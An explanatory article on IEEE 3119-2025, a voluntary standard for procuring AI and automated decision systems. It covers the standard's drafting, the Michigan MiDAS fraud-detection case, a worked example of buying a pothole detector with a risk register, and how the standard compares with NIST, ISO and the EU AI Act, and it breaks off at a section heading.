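# IEEE 3119: the standard for buying artificial intelligence and automated decision systems

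## What is IEEE 3119, and what problem is it meant to solve?

IEEE 3119-2025, the *IEEE Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems*, is a voluntary standard for organisations that buy AI, especially public agencies. It sets out steps for managing the risks of such a purchase, from defining the problem to monitoring the signed contract. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or helps a person make them, whether or not it uses machine learning.

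The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2025), a professional body better known for technical standards such as the one behind Wi-Fi, published the standard on 23 May 2025. The document has 177 pages, and the reseller Nimonik sells it for $179 as a download or $224 in print. A working group of volunteers began drafting the text in 2021 under the standards committee of IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology.

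### How a public purchase runs

Procurement is the formal process by which an organisation decides what it needs, chooses a seller, signs a contract and manages it. Governments regulate it heavily, and in the United States federal, state and local agencies can each follow their own procedures. Even so, *AI and Procurement*, a New York University primer (Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021), describes a fairly constant sequence. An agency defines a need, then writes a solicitation, often called a request for proposals, which describes the problem and invites companies to offer a solution. Companies bid, an official with authority to buy picks a vendor, the two sides negotiate a contract, and the vendor carries it out. IEEE 3119 treats contract monitoring as its own stage and separates the evaluation of the vendor from that of the product.

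In practice, Sloane and colleagues point out, vendors and consultants sometimes define what an agency needs, or create the impression that it needs something. An agency short of technical staff may go along with this without anyone checking whether AI is the right remedy.

### Why AI strains each step

When an agency buys a system for ranking or flagging people, it also accepts the vendor's decisions about which data to use, whom to test the system on and what to optimise. Sloane and colleagues regard these as policy choices made by a company, for which no official is accountable.

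Problems can begin when an agency defines what it needs. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture tried to detect fraud in its food stamp programme with software that flagged unusual transactions. On that evidence it barred some grocery stores in Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. The suspicious patterns, such as large purchases minutes apart, had an innocent explanation, which was that customers shopped in groups and bought meat in bulk to freeze. The vendor had assumed that unusual transactions were fraudulent, and an official who buys off-the-shelf software is unlikely to question that kind of assumption.

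AI also makes the solicitation harder to write. A buyer can require a payroll program to calculate tax correctly every time, but a statistical model will sometimes be wrong, so a useful requirement has to state how often it may be wrong and for whom. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) lists opacity, probabilistic outputs and loss of control among the concerns AI adds to the usual difficulties of buying information technology. According to the paper, principles such as human oversight rarely become concrete requirements.

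When bids arrive, the vendor knows far more about the product than the buyer does. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions about the system, including its data and performance. Twenty-two of the 39 fact sheets disclosed little or nothing about training data; one vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a figure. The forms are voluntary and mostly public, so vendors may have disclosed less in them than they would to a buyer who made disclosure a condition of the sale.

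The contract can then lock in the imbalance. Vendor contracts generally bar a college from inspecting or changing the model inside an early warning system, software that flags students at risk of dropping out. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this restriction using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They tested six methods of correcting a model's outputs without changing the model itself. The methods shifted errors between groups of students without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of them, as implemented, favoured groups that were already ahead. The findings suggest that buyers without access to a model may be unable to correct its disparities, but they come from one college and a research model, so they are weak evidence about any particular product.

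Acceptance testing on the day of delivery is not enough, because a system can behave differently once it is in use. Cari Miller, who worked on the standard, gave a second-hand example on the podcast of the US state procurement officials' association, NASPO (2025). A local government mounted an AI detector on rubbish trucks to find potholes, and the detector began to report homeless encampments as well.

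Buyers of ordinary software usually suffer from its faults themselves, so they have a reason to complain. An automated decision system's errors mostly affect people who didn't sign the contract. According to McConvey and colleagues, students in Ontario live with mistakes they can neither see nor contest.

### A case of harm: Michigan's fraud detection system

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency bought a system that harmed tens of thousands of people in this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor general found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) traces the decision to automate to these financial problems. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, helped the state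 prepare the request for proposals. In August 2011, the software company FAST Enterprises signed a contract to configure its off-the-shelf product for the agency. The system, called MiDAS, came into use around 2013.

Judge David Lawson described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. When the software found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It treated anyone who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having committed intentional fraud by default. It did the same to anyone who ticked certain boxes, even if they also stated that the mistake was unintentional, because it could not judge intent. It then issued the notices, demanded repayment with a penalty and intercepted tax refunds. If that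 did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she had not known about the questionnaire, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

Carr writes that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015, and gives an error rate of 93%. The rate comes from an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), so the two figures do not quite match. Some of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

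Redress was slow and partial. The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and refunded money it had taken. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to a $20 million settlement seven years later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the settlement, because the state's supreme court had limited the class to those from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. The agency's supervisors won a separate federal suit because the plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Four claimants who sued the contractors settled for $180,000, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

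Much of the MiDAS failure lay with the agency that bought the system, in what it asked for and how long it let the system run. MiDAS followed fixed decision rules rather than using machine learning, and Lawson called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". FAST wrote the code, but agency witnesses testified that the agency alone controlled the rules. CSG had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, but it had also advised that an examiner review each decision the system recommended. The agency automated the decisions anyway. A procedure for buyers could have addressed the agency's choices, provided that the agency followed it, while a rule aimed only at AI developers would not have covered them.

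### What a voluntary standard can compel

IEEE cannot require agencies to follow IEEE 3119. The standard covers process, so it prescribes steps to take and records to keep but sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness for products. An agency could complete every step and still choose a poor system, though it would have a record of its reasons.

The standard binds vendors only indirectly, through the solicitation and the contract. A buyer can refuse to consider a bid without test results, or insist on a clause that gives it access to the system for audits. Once the vendor has signed, that clause is enforceable like any other. This works only where the buyer has some bargaining power. A small town that wants a product from a large company may have to accept the company's terms.

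The standard becomes binding when a legislature cites it in a statute, a government requires it in its purchasing policy, or a single buyer writes it into a contract. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) points to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, used in US Defense Department purchasing, as a possible model for AI procurement standards. That certification has three tiers of requirements and mandatory compliance checks.

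Governments can also set binding rules for their agencies without an outside standard. In September 2024, the White House issued memorandum M-24-18, which set requirements for federal agencies that acquire AI (White House, 2024). A later memorandum has replaced it. An IEEE standard can remain active for ten years before it needs revision, so IEEE 3119, which is voluntary, may well outlast several sets of binding rules.

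### What the standard covers

IEEE says the standard "only addresses the procurement of commercial AIS products and services", where AIS stands for artificial intelligence systems. It covers purchases made under a formal contract or contract framework, deals with the risks that set AI apart from traditional technology, and supplements an agency's usual purchasing process. It gives no specific guidance on AI that an organisation develops in-house or that a public buyer and a private seller develop together, and no guidance on using AI as a buying tool, for instance to compare bids.

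The scope that IEEE originally approved in September 2021 also covered in-house and hybrid development, and older descriptions of the project still include them. The stated purpose, which has changed less, is to establish uniform definitions and process requirements, help organisations adapt the way they buy AI, and promote public engagement and the values of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's earlier work on the ethics of autonomous systems.

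Some common situations are borderline cases for this scope. A vendor's free trial may involve no formal contract. Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, told NASPO that free pilots can be dangerous because an agency finds it hard to withdraw once the product is part of its work. MiDAS, a commercial product configured to run the agency's own rules, would be hard to classify as either a purchase or joint development.

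### Earlier guidance, and what the authors found missing

Public buyers already had advice on acquiring AI. The World Economic Forum's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) observed that governments often lack experience in acquiring modern AI, and saw government purchasing as an influence on a young market. The UK government published its own *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) in June of that year. In May 2021, Richardson (2021) published *Best Practices for Government Procurement of Data-Driven Technologies*, a short guide to the key stages of a purchase. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its AI Accountability Framework a month later. GAO then gathered information from 13 companies on how they acquire AI, and found that its framework included elements of their practices.

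Some countries had gone beyond advice. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) reports that Brazil, Singapore and Canada built risk categories, disclosure requirements and assessments into their purchasing, with a checklist agencies must complete before acquiring certain AI tools. It also warns that such safeguards can become performative.

The New York University primer appeared in the summer of 2021, shortly before IEEE approved its own project that September. Sloane and colleagues wrote it after three expert discussions in a project that IEEE helped to support, and one of the five authors, John Havens, worked for IEEE's standards association. They identified six points of tension in public purchases of AI: definitions, process, incentives, institutional structures, technology infrastructure and liabilities. They found no agreed definition of "AI", "algorithm", an AI audit or an AI risk assessment.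 They also observed that procurement officers are expected to buy efficiently, and that their careers don't benefit if they slow a purchase down to look for harm. They called for a redefined procurement process, meaningful transparency, a network for sharing knowledge and the training of technologists for public service. They cautioned against assuming that procurement alone can change how companies design AI.

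The primer offered questions for agencies to ask but did not prescribe a procedure. As the project began, Waters wrote in IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* that no globally compatible standard gave governments uniform definitions or a process model for buying AI. Waters and Miller later made the broader argument that procurement of high-risk systems had remained unexplored compared with the design, development and adoption of AI, even though agencies owe the public a duty of care when they buy.

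## Who wrote the standard, and how was it tried out?

IEEE's standards board approved the project, numbered P3119, on 23 September 2021, and drafting took about three and a half years. Gisele Waters, the chair, had worked on IEEE 7000-2021, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. She wrote for IEEE that this work led to an invitation to lead the new group and help write its project authorization request, the document that sets an IEEE project's scope.

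Waters came from outside procurement. She has a doctorate in educational psychology, has taught at Nova Southeastern University for more than 20 years, and researches human-centred design. She told NASPO that she accepted because of a project at a community health centre, where she led the development of a clinic for older patients. The clinic had to combine complex blood data across its own and its vendors' software, which raised serious privacy problems. Waters found that no standard covered the purchase, and that the centre's legal and technical experts did not understand how AI changed diagnostics and privacy requirements.

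Cari Miller was a corporate strategist who had worked with AI in marketing. During her doctorate she studied the risks of AI to workers, and she kept thinking about the employers who had bought the tools. "Why wouldn't you stop this at the procurement doorstep?" she recalled thinking. She then contacted Waters, who had already started the project.

Miller's formal position in the working group is unclear. IEEE's project record lists Waters as chair and Christy Bahn as IEEE's program manager, but no vice-chair or secretary. NASPO introduced Miller as a co-founder of the AI Procurement Lab, which she and Waters later set up, and gave her no title in the working group. But Waters told NASPO that "we led" the experts who wrote the standard, which suggests that Miller had a senior role.

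### The working group

The group first met on 21 October 2021. Its starting roster had 48 people who had only expressed an interest, so the number who stayed to write the text may have been quite different. Most of the 48 were from North America, and twelve countries were represented: Argentina, Belgium, Canada, Chile, China, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Anyone could join free of charge, and nobody was paid.

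Waters set the group three opening tasks. The first was to collect definitions of AI and automated decision systems from around the world and agree on its own. The New York University primer had found such definitions lacking. The second was to gather cases of how countries had bought these systems, and the third was to decide what kind of process model could work across jurisdictions.

IEEE expected government bodies, vendors, community advocates, procurement experts, philanthropic organisations and members of the public to contribute. Looking back in 2025, Waters mentioned lawyers, social scientists, information technology specialists and AI developers. Neither account names any agency or company, so an outsider cannot tell how much influence working procurement officers or vendors had. This matters because procurement officers are best placed to notice a step that no office has time for,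 and vendors have their own reasons to prefer light disclosure requirements.

### The Electronic Privacy Information Center

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, described itself in April 2024 as "co-leading development of the forthcoming IEEE AI procurement standard". The phrase appears in a list of EPIC's credentials in *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget’s Request for Information* (2024), a submission by EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups also signed. EPIC did not explain what co-leading involved. It might have meant holding an office in the working group or being responsible for one part of the draft.

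The comment was addressed to the US Office of Management and Budget, which had asked for advice on how federal agencies should buy AI responsibly. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice thought the main gaps in federal purchasing were that vendors disclosed too little and that agencies had no good way to adjust a contract when new risks appeared.

They wanted each agency to do a needs assessment before writing a solicitation. The agency would consider how the available tools might affect people's rights and safety, and consult the affected communities. It would also compare buying a tool with building one itself and with a remedy that used no AI, and then publish the assessment.

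Before winning a contract, vendors would have to supply information including their testing and incident policies, the source and limits of their data, and enough test results for an independent audit. Vendors that reached the negotiating stage should expect to give deeper access, for example by depositing their source code and model weights with a third party in escrow. The public would see the same disclosures, except for trade secrets that the vendor strictly needed to withhold.

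The groups used social media monitoring as their test case. A vendor would have to state how often its software wrongly attributes negative attitudes to a post, and whether the software can recognise sarcasm. The groups thought the record of existing monitoring programmes was poor enough by itself to justify stopping new purchases.

EPIC made these demands of the federal government, and they are not clauses of IEEE 3119. The needs assessment resembles the standard's first process, problem definition. But EPIC was writing as an advocate to an office that can issue binding instructions, while the working group was seeking a text its members could agree on. Among related frameworks, EPIC's comment cited a risk management framework that Miller and Waters had published separately in 2024. It did not cite the draft standard's contents.

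### The search for a sandbox

The drafters wanted an agency to try their steps on a real purchase before anyone relied on them. They described this trial, which they called a sandbox, in *IEEE Spectrum*, IEEE's magazine. According to Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, the agency would work in a "safe space" with reduced legal constraints, where it could examine its existing procedures alongside the new ones.

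People also use "sandbox" for small trials of an AI product. Miller told NASPO about one at the US Internal Revenue Service, which used AI to clean up decades of untidy data, a little at a time, and learned about the technology as it went. A sandbox for P3119 would instead have tested how an agency buys.

The drafters approached 12 agencies, but only two looked like promising partners for a trial, an agency of the European Union and a consortium of local governments in the United Kingdom. Sumability reports that lengthy approvals and technical and political difficulties stood in the way. An agency that got through the approvals would probably have more staff and patience than most, so a successful trial there would be only modest evidence that a small town could follow the same steps.

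*Spectrum* returned to the subject on 15 May 2025, eight days before the standard came out. The working group had formed a partnership the year before, according to Ground News' *What to Look Out For When Acquiring AI Systems* (2025), a short summary of the article. The summary includes neither the partner's name nor any results. The partnership may be connected with one of the two candidates, but neither summary links them. Together, the summaries show that the drafters tried hard to arrange a test, but they include no finding that the procedure worked.

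### What changed in the drafting

The process model went through at least three versions. The 2021 plan had five stages, the draft the group offered to sandbox partners had a different five, and the published standard has six.

| Plan in 2021 | Draft offered for the sandbox | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Problem definition | Problem definition |
| Planning | | |
| Solicitation | | Solicitation preparation |
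| Critical evaluation of solutions | Vendor evaluation | Vendor evaluation |
| | Solution evaluation | Solution evaluation |
| Contract execution | Contract negotiation | Contract negotiation |
| | Contract monitoring | Contract monitoring |

*Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, an article from IEEE's standards association, calls the addition of solicitation preparation significant because it helps buyers ask for things like data transparency from the start. The addition restored one of the original stages, though the middle draft may have covered solicitation under another heading. A separate process for solicitation makes sense because it is one of a buyer's few sources of leverage over a vendor.

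The group also narrowed the scope by dropping in-house and joint development. This change had reached the draft by 13 December 2024, when Michael Roza posted IEEE's description of the draft on a Cloud Security Alliance forum. Roza's *IEEE P3119 IEEE Draft Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the old scope directly above a new abstract that covers only commercial off-the-shelf systems bought under a formal contract, so for a time the official description included a broader scope than the draft was designed to cover.

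IEEE gave no reason for the cut in the published scope. A plausible one is that much of the model concerns the relationship between a buyer and a seller. Vendor evaluation and contract negotiation are of little use to an agency whose own staff write the software. But the cut leaves such an agency without specific guidance from the standard, even though it can harm people in the same ways.

The intended reader also changed. The 2021 purpose was to help "agencies" adapt how they buy AI. IEEE now gives the published standard's purpose as supporting "organizations", so a private company can treat the standard as meant for it. The same clause still refers to buying AI "responsibly for the public interest", which fits a benefits office more naturally than a retailer.

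The emphasis also shifted. The original scope included a "participatory approach" and socio-technical considerations, meaning how a system and the people around it affect one another. The abstract that Roza posted is mostly about identifying, ranking, reducing and controlling risks, though public engagement remained one of the standard's stated purposes.

### Approval and publication

IEEE's Standards Review Committee, which makes recommendations to the standards board, backed Draft 8 by ten votes to none, with one abstention (IEEE SA, 2025). The board approved it on 27 March 2025. It was the only one of the ten new standards on the board's list of approvals that came from the Society on Social Implications of Technology (IEEE SA, 2025). IEEE published the standard on 23 May.

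The committee's vote is separate from the ballot, in which a different group votes and comments on the draft itself. The committee's ten votes show that the reviewers were satisfied. Neither list gives the ballot's date or result, so it is unclear how much disagreement there had been over the content.

### Who gains from the standard

Waters and Miller met through P3119 and founded the AI Procurement Lab while that work was under way. The Lab teaches organisations how to buy AI and publishes material on the subject. *How to Manage AI Procurement*, an interview with Miller in the trade publication Cybersecurity Law Report, rates that material among the most developed available. The Lab also worked with IEEE on an online course that applies the standard, and IEEE sells the course with volume discounts for companies, universities and governments.

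Both founders therefore stand to gain if buyers adopt the standard, and to gain more if buyers find they need help with it. IEEE also has an interest, since it sells the document and the course, and it recommends both at the end of its article on AI procurement. IEEE SSIT announced that IEEE's standards association gave Waters its Emerging Technology Award in 2025. Because the award comes from the standard's own publisher, it is weak evidence of the standard's effect on purchases.

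Such interests are common in technical standards, because the people willing to spend years drafting one without pay tend to work in the field. Membership was open and the draft had to pass a ballot, so two people could not write whatever suited them. The interests matter more for how the standard is described than for what it contains. Waters told NASPO that no other standards body had tackled procurement, and IEEE describes the standard as the first of its kind, but both have something to sell.

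## What does the standard ask a buyer to do?

IEEE 3119 adds risk management to the purchasing steps an agency already follows. It divides the work into six processes, from problem definition to contract monitoring. Waters told NASPO that the standard contains more than 26 tools, while IEEE advertises 26 in its course on the standard, mainly for analysing risk appetite, scoring vendors and keeping a risk register. IEEE's public descriptions don't show which tools belong to which process or list the records a buyer must keep, but the decisions made in each process give a fair idea of both.

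Miller thought the story of the pothole detector that began to report homeless encampments came from Tennessee, but she didn't say how the local government had acquired the device or whether it used cameras. Suppose a city wants to buy a similar system, with cameras, for its rubbish trucks and follows the standard from the start.

### The team and the risk cycle

Miller's "procurement team" includes the manager who needs the product, a procurement officer, and IT and legal specialists, with an ethicist for some purchases. Each notices different things. For example, a human resources specialist may know that a union number is sensitive, and the IT specialist can then label it and the procurement officer can protect it in the contract. According to Waters, the standard also defines what makes a team competent, including the ability to adapt to changing circumstances.

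The city would probably think to include a streets manager, a lawyer and a privacy specialist. It could easily leave out anyone who works with homeless people, because the purchase seems unrelated to them.

Throughout the six processes, the team repeats a cycle that IEEE describes as identifying, analysing, evaluating, prioritising, mitigating and controlling risks. In ordinary risk management, identifying a risk means writing down what could go wrong, and analysing it means working out how it could happen, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The team then evaluates each risk by comparing it with the level it has agreed to accept, and prioritises by deciding which risks to deal with first. It mitigates a risk by changing the product, the contract or the way staff use the system to make the harm less likely or less severe. It controls the risk by checking that the mitigation still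 works and repeating the cycle when something changes.

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Many organisations calculate it by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. They keep the scores in a risk register, a running list that also gives the remedy for each risk and the person responsible.

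A team filling in the register needs to know where to look for risks. The Center for Inclusive Change, which published two of Miller and Waters's guides, sent NIST a chart of the parts of an AI system's life, including training data, configuration, testing, input data, usage, redress and updates. The pothole detector's problem would fall under input data and usage, even though its algorithm may have recognised tents quite accurately.

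### Problem definition

In problem definition, the buyer describes a need without assuming that AI is the answer. Miller recommends looking for the root cause of the problem first. A pothole detector might help if the city learns about potholes too late, but if it already has a long list of reported potholes and too few repair crews, a detector would only make the list longer.

The streets manager and the crews are best placed to know which is true. IEEE SA also gives a role in this process to outside partners, such as a technology integrator that helps deploy AI systems. Such a partner has an obvious reason to conclude that the agency needs an AI system, which is the danger that the New York University primer described.

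The team also sets its risk appetite. *Risk Management Framework for AI Procurement* (Miller and Waters, 2024) advises buyers to do this at the start of each purchase and refer back to it throughout. For high-risk domains such as health, housing and public assistance, it points to the system's complexity and the effect its outcomes may have on human lives as indicators. This framework is separate from IEEE 3119, although the IEEE course also teaches a risk appetite analysis. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* gives the decision to senior leaders. That seems wise, since a department that wants a product may be too willing to accept risks that other people will bear.

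The danger of a pothole detector is that its camera could record everything else it passes on every street. The detector looks harmless by both indicators, and road repair is not among Miller and Waters's examples of high-risk domains. To find the danger, the team has to ask what the device could record as well as what the city wants it to record.

Miller told NASPO that a buyer should decide before procurement begins whether AI is too risky for the problem. If the risk seems tolerable, the buyer should ask whether it is willing to work to reduce that risk. She finds that some buyers skip this and assume they can leave all the mitigation to the vendor.

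The city might therefore decide not to buy AI at all. Truck crews could press a button when they see a pothole, or the city could advertise a telephone line for residents to report them. If the city rejects both options because the crews are busy and residents of some districts rarely call, its record would include a statement of the problem, the alternatives it rejected and why, its risk appetite and the first entries in the register. Abandoning the purchase costs least at this stage, but the city can still do so later if no bid meets its requirements or the product fails a test.

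### Solicitation preparation

The procurement officer and the lawyer then turn the need into requirements, with technical help from the IT specialist. IEEE SA expects buyers to ask at this point about data transparency, how mature a vendor's governance is, and how well it can adapt to new regulations.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* describes how to write such requirements by starting with an ethical principle, deriving a requirement from it, and then drafting a clause. For software that handles cases, the principle of human oversight might become a clause that lets an official override any recommendation and requires the system to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Michigan's MiDAS issued fraud findings that nobody had checked, so it would have failed that requirement.

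The city could treat privacy in the same way. The principle is that people on the street should not be the subject of a road survey, so the requirement is that the detector reports only road defects. In the solicitation, the city would ask each bidder to list every kind of object its software recognises and to state how many potholes it misses and how many false alarms it raises, with separate figures for wet roads and narrow streets.

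The Responsible AI Institute's *How Procurement Can Shape Responsible AI* (2024) reports that Miller, at a 2024 webinar, advised buyers to "interrogate user vulnerabilities and risks" during solicitation. The people most at risk from the pothole detector are not its users, so the city has to extend that advice to them. It should also publish its scoring method and the contract terms it will insist on, so that companies that cannot accept them do not waste time bidding. The solicitation is the main record, and it is more useful if the team notes which risk each requirement addresses.

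### Vendor evaluation and solution evaluation

IEEE 3119 has the buyer judge the company and the product in separate processes. A reliable company can offer a product that doesn't suit the buyer, and a company with a good product may refuse audits or go out of business before the contract ends. A buyer who combines the two judgments into a single score can miss either problem. If the pass mark is 6 out of 10, a vendor that scores 9 with a product that scores 4 averages 6.5 and passes, but it would fail if the vendor and the product each had to score 6.

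Vendor evaluation is mostly due diligence, and suits the procurement officer, the lawyer and someone who can read company accounts. They decide which bidders the agency could depend on for several years. They mainly use a scoring rubric, a table that describes a weak, adequate and strong answer for each criterion, so that two people who read the same bid should give it similar scores. They keep the completed rubric, with their reasons, as the record of the evaluation.

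At the webinar, Miller advised buyers to assess the vendor's ethics and risk practices. *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, also recommends checking the vendor's track record and looking for a clear way to report incidents. The city could call other towns that use the detector and ask whether it has ever reported anything besides potholes and, if so, what the vendor did.

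Solution evaluation needs technical staff and the people who will use the system. IEEE SA's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI Training* teaches buyers to assess whether a product is fit for purpose, safe, explainable and built with quality inputs. IEEE also lists impact assessment and human rights among the standard's keywords, so an accuracy test alone is unlikely to be enough. A product's inputs may come from other companies, which IEEE SA calls suppliers, such as a firm that sells training data or one that hosts the application.

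Vendors' documents are a weak basis for this judgement. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using them as a starting point and following up with conversation, testing or third-party review. One of the questions Waters set the working group in 2021 was "How will AI solutions out there impact us right here?", which a buyer can answer with much confidence only by testing the system locally.

The city might run the detector on a few trucks for a month, on routes in every district. Inspectors would count the potholes on some of the same streets to estimate how many the detector missed. Staff would read every alert, including those that had nothing to do with roads. If one route passed an encampment, the problem would probably appear within days. Before the trial, the city should sign a short agreement with an end date, because Waters's warning about free pilots applies here. The record would consist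 of the test results, an impact assessment and revised scores in the register.

### Contract negotiation

Miller recommends making a checklist of the required mitigations and writing them into the contract. The lawyer and the procurement officer negotiate with the vendor, and the streets manager confirms that the department can work under the terms. A participant in the IEEE course, Sandeep Bhat of the drug company GSK, listed four subjects that its sample clauses covered. Applied to the city's contract, they might look like this:

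- Intended use. The city may use the detector to find road defects, and may not use it to locate people or clear encampments.
- Data. The vendor deletes any image that shows no road defect, and may not use the city's images to train other products.
- Controls on the algorithm. The vendor switches off the recognition of anything except road defects, and cannot switch it on again without the city's consent.
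- Supervision in use. A named official reviews a sample of alerts each week and can suspend the system.

Bhat's list comes from a testimonial on the course page, so the standard's own headings may differ. The list overlaps with an earlier playbook in *AI Procurement* (Miller and Waters, 2023), which draws largely on work by the City of Amsterdam. The playbook starts with acceptable and unacceptable uses, then covers data quality and rights, transparency, monitoring, and specialised audits and inspections.

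Other organisations have proposed more detailed contract terms. The Council on Criminal Justice (2026), a US policy organisation, recommends that vendors give notice of any system change, that the system be revalidated after updates, and that the buyer have the right to refuse an update that alters the risk. For AI in public spaces, *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends that every contract give the city and independent reviewers access to data, models and logs, and name the office with authority to pause or terminate the system.

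How much of this a buyer can obtain depends on what it is buying. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* explains that a buyer can write its requirements into the contract for a customised system, but suggests comparing the vendor's standard licence with the buyer's needs when the product is off-the-shelf. IEEE 3119 covers commercial products, so many of its users will start from the vendor's licence and have to decide which gaps to negotiate over. The Partnership also warns that unrealistic demands can make negotiations fail, and that even a strict contract does not remove all risk.

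Some duties stay with the buyer whatever the contract says. Miller told NASPO that the vendor owes the buyer decent technology, but that the buyer must avoid misusing it, handle its own part of any incident and have a process for redress. "The vendor's not going to do that for you," she said. The city, for example, has to provide an office where someone who loses a tent because of a stray report can complain.

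By the time it is ready to sign, the city might have a register like the one below. The scores and the threshold are illustrative and do not come from the standard. The city has decided to mitigate any risk that scores above 9 and not to sign until every score is 9 or lower.

| Risk | Likelihood × severity before | Mitigation | Likelihood × severity after | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
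| Detector reports encampments and officials act on the reports | 4 × 5 = 20 | Software discards other objects on the truck; contract bans sharing with other departments | 2 × 4 = 8 | Streets manager |
| Detector misses more potholes in some districts | 3 × 4 = 12 | Test in every district; keep the telephone line open | 2 × 3 = 6 | Streets manager |
| Images of faces or number plates leak | 3 × 4 = 12 | Blur images on the truck; delete them after a few days | 2 × 3 = 6 | IT specialist |
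| An update adds new kinds of detection | 3 × 4 = 12 | Notice, retesting and a right to refuse | 2 × 4 = 8 | Contract manager |
| False alarms waste crews' time | 4 × 2 = 8 | None; the city accepts the risk | 4 × 2 = 8 | Streets manager |

In the first row, discarding other objects makes an encampment report less likely. If one still occurs, the ban on sharing reduces the harm, because the report should reach only the streets department.

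Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as a constant but trivial nuisance (5 × 1). A buyer could deal with this by sending every risk with a severity of 5 to a senior official, however unlikely it is. The scores are also judgements, so a team that is keen to buy can get under the threshold by changing a 3 to a 2. Written reasons for the scores make such a change easier to notice, especially if someone outside the department reviews them.

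### Contract monitoring

After signing, the contract manager checks whether the system still does what the city agreed to buy, using information from the vendor and the people who work with the system. At each review, the manager decides whether to continue, demand a correction, pause the system or end the contract. The IEEE course supplies monitoring templates. Completed templates, a log of incidents and complaints, and the updated register would form the record.

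What the manager measures can determine whether the city notices a problem. If the city tracks only the number of potholes found, the detector will look like a success even while it reports the locations of encampments. Reviewing a weekly sample of all alerts would reveal these reports.

Suppose the reports appear in the third month despite the filter. The city pauses the system, deletes the reports and finds out who has seen them. It raises the likelihood in the first row from 2 to 5, which takes the score from 8 to 20, well above the threshold. The vendor then has to correct the software and pass the local test again, or the city ends the contract.

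The local government in her story also wanted to add lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to find out how deep each pothole was. Such an upgrade collects new data about everything the truck passes. The city should return to problem definition and ask whether it needs to know the depth before a crew arrives.

### How the steps relate to NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act

IEEE SA describes IEEE 3119 as aligned with three better-known documents, which have different purposes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and says that the actions under them are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence. IEEE 3119 follows the order of a purchase. Roughly, setting the risk appetite falls under govern, problem definition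 under map, the two evaluations under measure, and the contract processes under manage. NIST is revising the framework, so these matches may change.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate is useful evidence in vendor evaluation, but it doesn't show whether a particular detector can distinguish a pothole from a puddle. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, observes that ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act both emphasise continuing risk management over a one-time assessment. Contract monitoring also supports continuing risk management.

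The EU AI Act is binding law and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. European public buyers can prepare for it more directly with model contract clauses than with IEEE 3119. A group supported by the European Commission drew up the clauses, and the Oregon State Bar says they largely follow these requirements. An agency could use the clauses within the standard's contract negotiation process.

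The claim of alignment is IEEE's own, and completing all six processes does not by itself make a buyer compliant with any law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI Act in 2026, but the course page still advertises support for complying with the 2024 Act. That Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. A buyer that wants similar protection has to check what the current law recognises.

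## Is the standard used, and is there evidence that it works?

IEEE 3119 has some citations and one documented recommendation, but there is little sign of adoption and no measured effect on purchases. Even adoption would not by itself show that the standard improves purchases.

### From citation to adoption

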